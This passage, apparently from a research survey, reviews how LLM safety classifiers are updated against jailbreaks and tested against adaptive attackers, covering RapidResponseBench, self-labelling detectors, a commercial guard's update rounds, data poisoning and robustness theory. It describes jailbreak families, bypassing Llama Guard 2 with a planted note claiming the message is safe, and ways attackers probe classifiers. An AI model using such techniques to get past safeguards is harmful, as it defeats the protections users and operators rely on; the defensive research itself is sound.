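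*Xuanwu* (2026), which describes another industrial moderation model, does report an adversarial test of reading text in images. Its developers also used GRPO to train the model to detect spam. They rewarded it for giving the correct label, following the format and copying out the violating text accurately, with penalties for missed or invented characters. A program can check the copied text, so it is harder for the model to earn that reward with a plausible but empty explanation, though someone has to transcribe the violating text in each training image. GRPO raised the score on the adversarial test from 76.42% to 82.82%. The test uses existing images, so it doesn't measure how many fonts, layouts or backgrounds a spammer would have to try before an image got past the model.

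## Experiments that learn from one observed attack

Operators often learn of a new jailbreak only after it has worked on their own model. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that operators accept that some attacks will succeed, look for them, and retrain the classifier quickly enough to block others of the same kind. With one observed example from each of six families of attack, the paper's best method cut the success rate of new attacks from those families by 99.6%, and of unseen variants by 93.6%. At least two companies now update their classifiers this way. Results from one of them suggest that an update can block kinds of attack the operator has already seen, but does little against new kinds.

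### Accepting that some attacks succeed

Peng and colleagues asked how few examples of a new attack a classifier would need in order to block further examples of it, rather than whether it could resist every attack. They chose this question because fixed defences had a poor record. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best ones within hours of release, and computer vision researchers had made limited progress on a similar problem despite a decade of work and thousands of papers.

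Fixed classifiers have improved since then, at least against a narrow set of grave harms. Cunningham and colleagues report that people spent over 1,700 hours attacking their system without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably gets detailed answers to all the forbidden questions in a set. Smaller failures are still possible, so an operator needs a way to fix them.

### Six families of attack and their variants

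The team's benchmark, RapidResponseBench, uses six published families of attack. For each family, the researchers also prepared a variant and kept it out of the defence's training data.

| Family | How it works, in general terms | What changes in the unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites a request until the target answers | Some words are also disguised |
| ReNeLLM | The request is part of a harmless-looking task | A different task |
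| Skeleton Key | The prompt asks for a warning instead of a refusal | An additional instruction |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | The prompt contains many examples of harmful answers | More examples |
| Crescendo | A conversation moves gradually towards the forbidden topic | Encoded messages |
| Cipher | The request is in code | A different code |

They ran the attacks on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. One set supplied successful attacks for a defence to learn from. Another tested the defence on the same version of each attack, and the third tested it on the unseen variant. The targets were GPT-4o and two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama Guard 2 checked the user's requests to each model but not the answers. To measure false alarms, they counted refusals of ordinary queries from WildChat.

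Llama Guard 2 initially blocked every many-shot attack, because those prompts are full of openly harmful text. The researchers got past it by telling the filter, in a note added to each message, that the message was safe. OpenAI later found that gpt-oss-safeguard was similarly prone to following instructions that users planted.

### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

All five defences in the study rely on a step the team calls jailbreak proliferation. Llama 3.1 70B receives an observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. It summarises the strategy behind the jailbreak, then writes a prompt that applies it to the other request. The team generated 1,000 prompts this way for each jailbreak family, spread evenly over many harmful requests, regardless of how many real examples of the family the defence had observed.

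This resembles generating training data from a policy, but the model imitates the form of an attack instead of interpreting a rule, and it makes different mistakes. In one case, the model had to write a request for bomb-making instructions and instead asked how to build a device that warns a community of emergencies. The defence would then learn from a harmless question labelled as a jailbreak. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that many generated prompts fail in this way, but describe no step for removing them.

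Such mistakes apparently did less damage here than the unchecked labels did in Mazza and Levi's experiment. This may be because the filter mostly had to recognise the form of an attack, which a failed imitation often preserves. But the filter could then learn to block harmless requests that have the same form, and testing it on WildChat queries would rarely reveal this.

### The five defences

Each defence uses the observed jailbreaks, their generated variants and harmless WildChat queries in a different way:

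- Guard fine-tuning trains Llama Guard 2 with LoRA on about 5,000 or 6,000 jailbreaks and the same number of harmless queries. The team then reset the threshold so that the system refused as many harmless queries as before.
- The regular-expression defence has Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a text pattern for each jailbreak. If the pattern misses the jailbreak or matches a harmless query, the model tries again, up to five times. The filter blocks any prompt that matches at least one of the finished patterns.
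- The embedding defence trains a logistic regression on embeddings of the prompts.
- The few-shot defence finds the five known jailbreaks most similar to a new prompt and puts them in Llama Guard 2's input as examples.
- The defensive suffix is a short text that the system adds to the user's prompt to remind the main model of its principles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a suffix for each known jailbreak and revises it until the model refuses the jailbreak but still answers a harmless request. For a new prompt, the system uses the suffix from a similar jailbreak.

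Only the first four are classifiers, since the suffix changes how the main model responds and leaves the decision to it.

### Results after one example of each family

Guard fine-tuning was the most effective defence on both tests. The reported reductions are relative to the original success rate. For example, if half of all attacks succeeded before the update, about 1 in 500 would succeed afterwards, or 1 in 31 for the unseen variants.

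Regular expressions also cut the success rate on the same families by a factor of more than 15 after one example. They lost much more of their effect on the unseen variants, as did the embedding classifier. This makes sense for a defence that looks for particular wording, because attacks of the same version often share phrases even when the harmful requests differ, and a variant can change those phrases. The few-shot defence lost less on the variants, and the suffix sometimes worked better on them than on the original attacks.

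Peng and colleagues measured how much the generated variants contributed by comparing training sets of equal size. One set repeated the single observed jailbreak from each family, and the others replaced some or all of the repeats with variants. Averaged over both tests, attacks succeeded 12% of the time against a guard fine-tuned on repeats and about 1.3% of the time against one fine-tuned with the maximum number of variants. Variants roughly halved the attack success rate for regular expressions and embeddings. They hardly helped the suffix, which had done better than guard fine-tuning when neither used variants.

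The generator's capability mattered less. Among several models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, replacing the weakest with the strongest lowered the attack success rate against guard fine-tuning by about 40%, though not every step up in capability helped. The other defences gained little. An operator with a limited budget would probably do better to generate more variants with an ordinary open-weight model than to pay for a stronger one.

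All the defences increased refusals of WildChat queries, but guard fine-tuning increased them the least. The harmless training examples also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues note that the guard may have partly adapted to that dataset. A service whose users write differently could see more false alarms.

The defence used very few labels compared with earlier experiments. It used six observed successful attacks in total, or five for GPT-4o, which the many-shot attack never broke. Automated filters had already screened the harmless queries, so nobody had to label those by hand. But, as in Kim's experiment, the defence started from a trained guard model.

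### Test attacks that could not respond to the update

The unseen variants are meant to imitate attackers who change their methods after an update. But the researchers wrote them in advance, so they aren't adapted to what the updated filter blocks. The 93.6% reduction therefore measures how well the filter generalises to variants the researchers thought of.

PAIR uses a language model to revise its prompt when the target refuses, and Crescendo uses one to steer the conversation. Peng and colleagues could fairly easily have added a more demanding test by running both again on the updated system and letting them respond to its decisions. They warn that attackers who know how the defence adapts might design attacks around it, and call for further research on this.

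The benchmark also has no test on an attack family outside the six the filter learned from, so the results cannot show whether learning some kinds of attack helps with others.

According to Peng and colleagues, rapid response also depends on conditions outside the benchmark. The operator has to notice new jailbreaks before malicious users exploit them much, and then update the system quickly. The harm should also be of a kind that builds up over many exchanges, because an update comes too late if a single answer can do serious damage. Later work provides some evidence on each condition.

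### Noticing a new kind of attack

RapidResponseBench assumes that the operator can identify successful jailbreaks after they occur. But not all harmful answers come from new jailbreaks, and the operator of a large service cannot read every conversation.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, studied how a detector could keep up with new jailbreaks without new human labels. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated between February and December 2023. They trained a Llama 3.2 3B detector on the first month of data. Each week, the detector labelled the new prompts and the team retrained it on those labels. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

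| Detector | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on the true labels | 99.7% |

Self-labelling worked because jailbreaks changed slowly in these data. Most of the prompts came from 76 templates, which the team sampled by popularity and combined with different harmful requests. A detector would therefore receive many of the same templates week after week. The team had also removed the harmless forum prompts, which were mostly elaborate role-play, so the test gives little evidence about false alarms on that kind of text.

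The method's benefit also depended on the amount of initial labelled data. With one week of initial labels (about 550 prompts if the data were evenly spread) instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 98.0% for the detector that was never retrained. At a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%, retraining still improved detection by about two percentage points.

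Self-labelling failed on attacks that looked completely different from those in the dataset. Piet and colleagues tested the detector on two such attacks, both automated. Among the prompts that drew a harmful answer from the main model, it caught 10% for one attack and 14% for the other. A detector that labels its own training data will then train on the missed prompts as if they were harmless.

Piet and colleagues propose judging a prompt by what it does instead of how it is written. When the main model gives a harmful answer, a program separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tries it with ten other requests that the model normally refuses. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the program reports a jailbreak. This check caught 51% and 79% of the harmful prompts from the two unfamiliar attacks. Its false alarm rate was about 1%, so the researchers suggest using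 it to find cases for human analysts, who could then supply the observed attacks that rapid response needs.

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole process. Its small guard model, based on GPT-2, measures how far a prompt's internal representation lies from those of its training texts. If the distance is large, the system treats the prompt as a new jailbreak and updates the guard with LoRA. In the paper's tests, the detector identified unfamiliar jailbreaks with an F1 of 96.1%, and the guard needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance against a new attack.

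Distance works well for detecting attacks with an unusual form, such as code or encoded text, but poorly for detecting harmful content in ordinary language. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, ran AdaptiveGuard on six threats from a commercial service. It marked no texts from the two kinds of misinformation as unfamiliar, so it never learned them. For the other four, it marked only 20% to 60% of the texts as unfamiliar.

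### Updates in a commercial product

Ming and colleagues describe the longest published trial of this kind of updating. The trial used a guard model that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, built on an open-weight Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Several of the researchers worked at Sangfor, and the figures are the company's own.

A Sangfor security team starts each round by confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training texts, half of them harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, some of the harmless texts have the same form as the attacks, so the guard has to learn that the form alone is not a violation. Other language models check the labels. A program then drops many of the texts that the current guard classifies correctly and confidently. The company trains a new guard on everything it has kept from this and earlier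 rounds.

One round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further help. It failed twice on an attack in a language that is rare on the web, because the models that write the training texts are weak in such languages.

The table gives F1 in percent for the six threats that Ming and colleagues report in detail, in the order the guard learned them. Most of the test texts come from real traffic.

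| Threat | Original guard | Just before its own round | After its own round | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
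| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The guard learned every threat and forgot almost none of them. The final scores are somewhat inflated, because the system releases a new guard only if it reaches an F1 of at least 95% on the new threat, and the published scores appear to be the ones used for that decision.

Training the guard on earlier threats did little to help it detect later ones. Before the guard was trained on each of the last five threats, its score on that threat was only 3 to 11 points above the original guard's. Even after learning two other jailbreak techniques, it had an F1 of only 68.7% on the mathematical disguise. In this round-by-round setup, many attacks from every new family get through until the guard is trained on that family. RapidResponseBench could not have shown this, because the defence always learned from every family in the test.

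One attempt to improve the guard may have made the next threat harder to detect. In the role-play round, supervised training alone left the guard short of the release threshold, so the system added reinforcement learning. This raised F1 on role-play from 93.5% to 98.4% and also raised it on the four earlier threats. However, F1 on the mathematical disguise, which the guard had not yet learned, fell from 73.2% to 68.7%. This is only one comparison, but it is a reason to test each update on attacks absent from the training data.

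Ming and colleagues also tested the guard on published attacks that use the same three jailbreak techniques but did not come from Sangfor's traffic. On the classical Chinese attack, F1 rose from 74.8% with the original guard to 94.0% after all six rounds, which is good evidence that the guard learned the technique and not only Sangfor's examples. The other two attacks are less informative because Qwen3Guard 8B, a guard model without these updates, scored 96.9% and 91.4% on them, close to the final guard's 97.1% and 92.4%.

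The original guard also flagged 67% of harmless role-play texts. After the update it flagged 1.7%, so retraining on a new attack can also reduce false alarms. The harmless examples and the easier texts were important for this. Training only on texts that the guard misclassified or classified with low confidence gave an F1 on role-play and gambling 8 to 9 points lower than the full method did. Meta's 61 disagreement examples were enough on their own, but that model was learning to apply one policy, while Sangfor's guard had to learn a new threat without losing its existing abilities.

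Sangfor's system needs 30 examples per threat, not one. Its automatic search for new kinds of harmful content also reports only groups of at least 30 similar conversations, so the security team might never notice an attacker who used a new method a few times and then stopped. The system handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it could not learn an attack like Crescendo, which needs several turns.

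### Corrupted examples

A system that learns from attacks lets attackers supply some of its training data. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that attackers who control the observed jailbreaks could corrupt 1% of the training samples and make the retrained classifier block chosen harmless texts or pass certain jailbreaks. Ming and colleagues keep a person at the start of each round partly to prevent this, but they did not test how well a reviewer would recognise a corrupted example. Full automation would speed up updates but remove that check.

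### Speed and the kind of harm

Anthropic adopted rapid response for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as part of its protections against the model helping with biological weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites the research by Peng and colleagues as an important reason for believing that quick fixes are feasible. Anthropic looks for new jailbreaks by running slower classifiers on past conversations, paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, and hiring firms to watch public forums and black markets. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak.

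According to the same report, changes to the classifiers can often be ready in 1 to 10 days, but fixing a more basic weakness exposed by an attack may take weeks or months. Retraining is therefore only part of the delay. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours are counted from when someone starts to confirm a threat, and neither company reports how long new attacks typically went unnoticed before that.

Whether a delay of several days is acceptable depends on the harm. Anthropic expects that someone without specialist training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make such a weapon. An update after ten days could interrupt that work if the company has noticed the jailbreak. But Anthropic acknowledges that a person might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without the model. It also says its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. In those cases, blocking later attempts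 doesn't undo the harm, because the attacker already has the answer.

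## What theory says about few labels and robustness

A shortage of labels limits what an operator can learn from testing a classifier, and it may also limit how robust the classifier can become. If a test on 100 harmless texts produces no false alarms, the true false alarm rate could still be almost 3%. In a statistical model that researchers at MIT and Google published in 2018, one labelled example can be enough for high accuracy on ordinary inputs, but the number needed for accuracy under attack grows roughly with the square root of the number of input coordinates. Later research found that most of these examples don't need labels. The model differs from text classification in ways that make its numbers hard to apply there.

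### What a test without errors can establish

Suppose a classifier has a true false alarm rate of p, and an operator tests it on n harmless texts drawn independently from its traffic. The chance that it flags none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

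Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that researchers can choose another confidence level. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the test produces one false alarm instead of none, the same reasoning gives a 95% bound of about 4.7/n.

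| Harmless texts tested | Upper bound, no false alarms | Upper bound, one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

In the earlier example of a service where one request in 1,000 is harmful, precision was 47% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 3%, it would be only 2.9%. A test on 100 texts with no false alarms can't distinguish between these two rates. It takes about 3,000 texts with no false alarms to support a rate of 0.1%, and a classifier has a good chance of passing that test only if its true rate is well below 0.1%. A classifier with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would pass 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.01% would pass 74% of the time.

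The rule works the same way for missed violations. A classifier that catches all 40 harmful texts in a test may still miss up to about 7% of such texts. Drug safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 150 of 3,000 harmless test texts are in Swahili and the classifier flags none of the 3,000, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.1% overall and 2% in Swahili.

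The test texts have to be independent, and often they aren't. Most of the 3,900 jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues collected came from 76 templates. If a detector caught every one, treating the jailbreaks as independent would give an upper bound of 3/3,900, or less than 0.1%, on its miss rate. Counting each template once gives a bound of about 4%, which is more relevant to an operator who expects new templates.

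Reusing the test texts to choose a classifier also makes the rule invalid. Suppose an operator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 harmless texts and keeps one that produces no false alarms. Even if every prompt had a true false-alarm rate of 3%, the chance that at least one would produce no false alarms on those texts is about 60%, assuming the prompts' errors are independent.

For robustness, the most important assumption is that the test texts resemble those the classifier will receive in use. This assumption fails under attack, because attackers look for texts that the classifier gets wrong. For example, an adapted attack often got past McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues' Gemma classifier on requests where static attacks had always failed. If a classifier misses 0.1% of rewordings, even an attacker who picks them at random has a 95% chance of getting at least one through in 3,000 independent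 tries.

### One example for accuracy, more for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked whether robustness takes more training examples than ordinary accuracy. In their main model, each example is a list x of d numbers with a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

x = yθ* + noise.

The average of class +1 is the vector θ*, and the average of class −1 is −θ*. Each example is its class average plus normally distributed noise, which is independent in each coordinate and has standard deviation σ. The vector θ* has d coordinates and length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The ordinary error is the share of new examples that the classifier gets wrong. For the robust error, an attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε, and an example counts as an error if any such change produces the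 wrong answer.

The classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. Its weights w are the average of yx over the n training examples, so it adds the examples of one class and subtracts those of the other. This is almost the same calculation as the difference-of-means probe. Schmidt and colleagues proved three results, in which each c is a different constant:

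- If σ is at most c × d^(1/4), one example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%, with high probability.
- Under a similar limit on σ, c × ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%, for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. For smaller ε, one example is enough.
- If σ equals c × d^(1/4) and θ* is drawn at random, no learning algorithm can do much better than a robust error of 50% with fewer than c × ε²√d / log d examples. A classifier that always gives the same answer also has a robust error of 50%.

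For d = 10,000, √d is 100 and d^(1/4) is 10. With ε = 1/4, the explicit version of the second result guarantees robustness with 64ε²√d = 400 examples, provided that σ is at most 0.31. The explicit lower bound, ε²σ²/(8 ln d), is far below one example, so it places no useful limit on the number needed at this d. The theorem describes how the number of examples grows with d, but does not determine the number itself.

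Exact formulas give a better idea of the number. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, derive them for any linear classifier in this model:

ordinary error = Q( w·θ* / (σ‖w‖) )

robust error = Q( (w·θ* − ε Σ|wᵢ|) / (σ‖w‖) ),

where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The attacker's best move is to shift every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the total by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes.

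The table applies these formulas to d = 10,000, σ = 6 and ε = 1/4, with every coordinate of θ* equal to 1 or −1. In every row, the average total before the attack is about 10,000 in the correct direction.

| Training examples | Average size of a weight | Amount the attack subtracts | Standard deviation of the total | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.85 | 12,130 | 3,650 | 0.3% | 72% |
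| 2 | 3.48 | 8,700 | 2,620 | 0.007% | 31% |
| 5 | 2.29 | 5,720 | 1,720 | below 0.001% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1.72 | 4,300 | 1,290 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

With one example, the weights consist mostly of that example's noise. This does little harm to ordinary accuracy, because the noise in a new example is unrelated to it, so most of the products cancel out when summed over 10,000 coordinates. But an attacker can exploit every weight, including those that are pure noise, and changing each coordinate by 1/4 is enough to reverse most decisions. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, which leaves less noise for the attacker to exploit.

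In this example, robustness takes five labels and ordinary accuracy takes one. The guarantee of 400 assumes much lower noise, and at that level the formula gives almost no robust errors even with one example. The gap between robustness and ordinary accuracy widens as d grows. If σ stays at 0.6 × d^(1/4), a robust error below 1% takes 23 examples for a million coordinates and about 170 for 100 million, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

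The proof of the lower bound shows why a better algorithm wouldn't close the gap in this model. After a few examples, a learner has only a rough estimate of θ*, and every coordinate of that estimate may be smaller than ε. An attacker can then subtract the estimate from examples of class +1 and add it to those of class −1, so that the two classes look the same given what the learner knows.

To do this, the attacker needs the training examples but not the classifier, and the same shift works on a whole class. As Schmidt and colleagues note, the lower bound therefore also covers changes in the data that aren't made in response to the classifier. A classifier trained on too few examples could fail against static attacks for the same reason.

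Their experiments on images showed a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a network trained to resist attack classified about 87% of new images correctly, but only 47% when the images were attacked. It classified the attacked training images almost perfectly, so the weakness appeared mainly on new examples. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, ordinary accuracy reached its maximum with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did.

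### When rounding removes the gap

In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, each coordinate is 1 or −1 and matches its class with probability 1/2 + τ. When d = 10,000, one example is enough to get an ordinary error of at most 1% if the match rate is about 62%. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to resist small attacks. If ε is more than 3τ (about 0.37 here), every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one in six, however many examples it learns from.

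A simple non-linear step solves the problem. Rounding each coordinate to 1 or −1 before classifying undoes any change smaller than 1. For instance, if an attacker lowers a coordinate from 1 to 0.2, it rounds back to 1. One example is then enough for robustness as well. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white, a rounding step also greatly reduced the number of training images the network needed. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colours vary continuously.

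Some text disguises resemble these small changes. A program can convert lookalike characters and odd spacing to standard text before the classifier reads it, so the classifier doesn't need labelled examples of those tricks. But no comparable program can reverse every rewording of a request.

### Extra examples without labels

In the Gaussian model, the extra examples that robustness requires can be unlabelled. Carmon and colleagues proved this for self-training, in which a classifier trained on a few labelled examples labels the unlabelled ones and a second classifier learns from those. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) independently found that one labelled example is enough alongside on the order of ε²√d unlabelled ones.

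Self-training works here even though some of the assigned labels are wrong, as long as the first classifier is right clearly more than half the time. If a third of the labels are wrong, they cancel an equal number of correct ones, and the signal in the average shrinks to a third of its length. Its direction stays the same, so about nine times as many examples make up for the loss.

Both teams tested the idea on images. They trained networks to keep their predictions the same when an attacker changed an image slightly, an objective that requires no human labels. The table gives accuracy under attack. The attacks differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

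| Test | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images | With labels for all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels (Uesato and colleagues) | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels (Uesato and colleagues) | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| SVHN, 73,000 labels (Carmon and colleagues) | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

Unlabelled images provided between 91% and 96% of the improvement that labelled ones did, but this depended on the type of training. When Carmon and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled images for ordinary self-training, without simulated attacks, the network classified 96.4% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly but got none right under attack.

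Self-training seems promising for safety classifiers because chatbot operators usually have plenty of unlabelled text, but there are two difficulties. First, most traffic has little to do with any particular violation. Carmon and colleagues calculated that if only half the unlabelled examples are relevant, self-training needs twice as many relevant ones, or four times as many examples in total. Second, their model makes harmless examples unusually informative, because the two classes are mirror images and an example of either reveals the direction between them. In real traffic, harmless examples such as recipe requests reveal little about how people disguise requests for weapons.

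The first classifier may also be wrong about exactly the texts that matter, as Piet and colleagues' self-labelling detector was on unfamiliar attacks. Collecting more unlabelled prompts would not correct such errors.

### From coordinates to sentences

The limit ε has no clear equivalent for text. An attacker can reword a request so that it shares no words with the original, which may change the activations that a probe reads by far more than a small ε. But the attacker can only change activations by choosing words, and probably can't push thousands of activation values in the worst direction at once. The theorem could therefore overstate or understate how hard robustness is for a language classifier.

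It is also unclear which value of d to use. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, but if texts differ mainly along a few dozen directions, the relevant dimension may be much smaller. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers on how training data affects robustness. It concludes that robust models need more examples than accurate ones, and that the number depends on the dimension and distribution of the data. But it warns that most of the theory uses simple artificial data and most of the experiments use only images.

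The lower bound also assumes that the learner has no prior information about θ*. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm with prior knowledge of the right direction could do better. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) shows how much prior knowledge can help with ordinary accuracy. In a simple version of its example, only one of d coordinates is non-zero in each input, and its sign gives the label. A standard fully connected network has to guess whenever the non-zero coordinate did not appear in training, so it needs at least d/2 examples, or 5,000 when d is 10,000. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, can learn this kind of task from a small number of examples that doesn't grow with d.

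Pretraining may give a language model a similar advantage. Aziz and colleagues reused a harmfulness direction from other languages and adjusted it with one or two labelled prompts per class, which would hardly have worked if the model did not already represent harm. But a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests when they are plainly worded may not do so when they are disguised. The classifiers that Alderete and colleagues tuned were less accurate on a set that included disguised requests than on familiar prompts. The theorem gives a reason to expect less robustness than ordinary accuracy suggests, though differences between the datasets could also explain this gap. The theorem doesn't set a minimum number of labels for a language classifier.

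## Tests by attackers who adapt to the classifier

McKenzie and colleagues' two-example classifier let through 0% of ClearHarm requests under static attacks but 71% under an attack tailored to its pipeline. Anthropic trained a classifier on far more data, and people who attacked it for more than 1,700 hours found only one serious weakness. The two tests differ in too many other ways to tell how much the extra data helped. No published study appears to have trained one classifier on a wide range of label counts and tested each version against an adaptive attacker.

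### What makes a test adaptive

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows a classifier is present, learns at least whether each attempt got through, and has a stated limit on attempts, hours or computing time. Without a stated limit, a low success rate is hard to interpret, because an attacker who gives up after five attempts will rarely get past even a mediocre classifier.

*IH-Challenge* (2026) reports a test of this kind with human attackers. IH-Challenge is a dataset for training models to put trusted instructions ahead of untrusted ones. The researchers asked 127 remote workers to attack GPT-5 Mini, a version of it trained on the dataset, and that trained version with an output monitor. The workers could refine their attacks after each failure, and the bounty was usually $510.

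| System | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Trained version | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Trained version with monitor | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The workers broke about one task in 14 against the third system, even though the last column alone makes it look almost unbreakable. The monitor's benefit is uncertain because the difference between 11.7% and 7.1% amounts to about a dozen tasks and the workers made fewer attempts per task against the monitored system. The tasks involved conflicting instructions instead of harmful content, so the rates don't apply to safety classifiers.

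Tehabsim and colleagues deliberately used static attacks and left out adaptive ones, because they wanted to know whether jailbreak detectors have gaps even against published attacks. Such a test can show that a detector is inadequate for some uses, but a detector that passes may still fail against an attacker who adapts.

### What the attacker can see

McKenzie and colleagues describe an attacker's access by how far the attacker can separate the parts of the system and by whether the attacker has only the parts' decisions or also their weights. In practice, this gives roughly four levels, from least access to most.

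| Access | What the attacker learns | Where this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Block or pass only | Whether the system answered | A hosted service whose refusals all look alike |
| Which component blocked | Whether the input classifier, the main model or the output classifier stopped the attempt | A hosted service whose refusals differ in wording or timing |
| Scores | How close the text came to passing | A service that returns the classifier's score |
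| Full weights | Every internal calculation, including how a change to the text would affect the score | A classifier that anyone can download |

Suppose a classifier blocks requests that score above 0.5, and two versions of a request score 0.95 and 0.55. An attacker who sees only the decisions learns that both were blocked, while one who sees the scores also learns that the second came close to passing and can keep revising that version. Some companies give attackers more access than they may intend by offering their moderation classifier as a separate service, which lets people test texts on it without using the chatbot.

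### What changes when the weights are public

An attacker who downloads a classifier can study it offline for as long as they have computing time. The operator receives no suspicious requests during this work and has no account to close. The attacker may make most of their failed attempts before trying the live service.

Keeping the tuned part of a classifier private helps, but probably less when that part is small. A ten-vector soft prompt for T5 XXL has 40,960 values, while the public base model has 11 billion. An attacker who knows the base model and can guess the policy could build a rough copy and practise attacks on it. In a related test, McKenzie and colleagues developed an attack on classifiers built from a different open model, then used it against the two-example classifier, where it succeeded on 33% of ClearHarm requests. However, they had checked candidate attacks against the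 target's components before choosing one.

They recommend that developers avoid publishing a safeguard or any closely related model, and that developers train the safeguard on proprietary data or start from a private pretrained model. A team with 80 labels can keep them private but can rarely afford to pretrain its own model.

When the main model is also open-weight, anyone who hosts it can switch the classifier off, so the classifier restricts only the users of a hosted service. That is enough for a school that wants to stop students from requesting finished essays from its tutoring service, because the school has no reason to switch it off. But the classifier does little to keep dangerous weapons knowledge from someone who can run the same model at home.

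### Few labels and adaptive attacks

*JBShield* (2025) comes closest to testing a few-label classifier against adaptive attacks at several label counts. The classifier uses a model's activations and needs 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful prompts and 30 jailbreaks for each kind of attack. The paper compared sets of 10 to 50 examples on Mistral 7B. Ten examples of each type were enough to detect most kinds of jailbreak, and for two kinds, adding more led to overfitting.

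JBShield's developers also reported a 0% success rate for attacks modified to evade it on Llama 3 8B. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) attacked the detector on the same model, with full access to its calculations and up to 600 optimisation steps per prompt. The attack's success rate averaged 46.2% over five configurations and was 53.4% in the best one, counting only prompts for which it produced a candidate. The best configuration produced candidates for 88 of 100 prompts, so it succeeded on about 47 of the 100. The earlier 0% was probably due more to a weak attack than to a strong detector.

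Derya and Sunar report that the attack still worked when they recalibrated JBShield with 10 to 50 examples. They attribute this to the detector's structure, which more examples would not change. But they recalibrated with at most 50 examples, so their results don't show what would happen with 500 or 5,000. JBShield also uses its examples to estimate a few directions in the activations, so a language model fine-tuned on more labels might behave differently.

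Changing the design helped more. Derya and Sunar built a replacement that checks activations at several layers and positions and needs no jailbreak examples. When they attacked this detector with full knowledge of how it works, their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. Like JBShield's developers, they were attacking their own defence, and an outside team might succeed more often. Derya and Sunar also cite earlier work in which attackers bypassed detectors based on a similar measure of distance.

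*Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (2023) found that adding examples improved accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial texts. However, it used a fixed set of adversarial texts and tested general language tasks, such as judging sentiment. Schmidt and colleagues' theory also gives a reason to expect more labels to help, but nobody seems to have measured the benefit for a safety classifier under adaptive attack.

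### Anthropic's data-rich classifier

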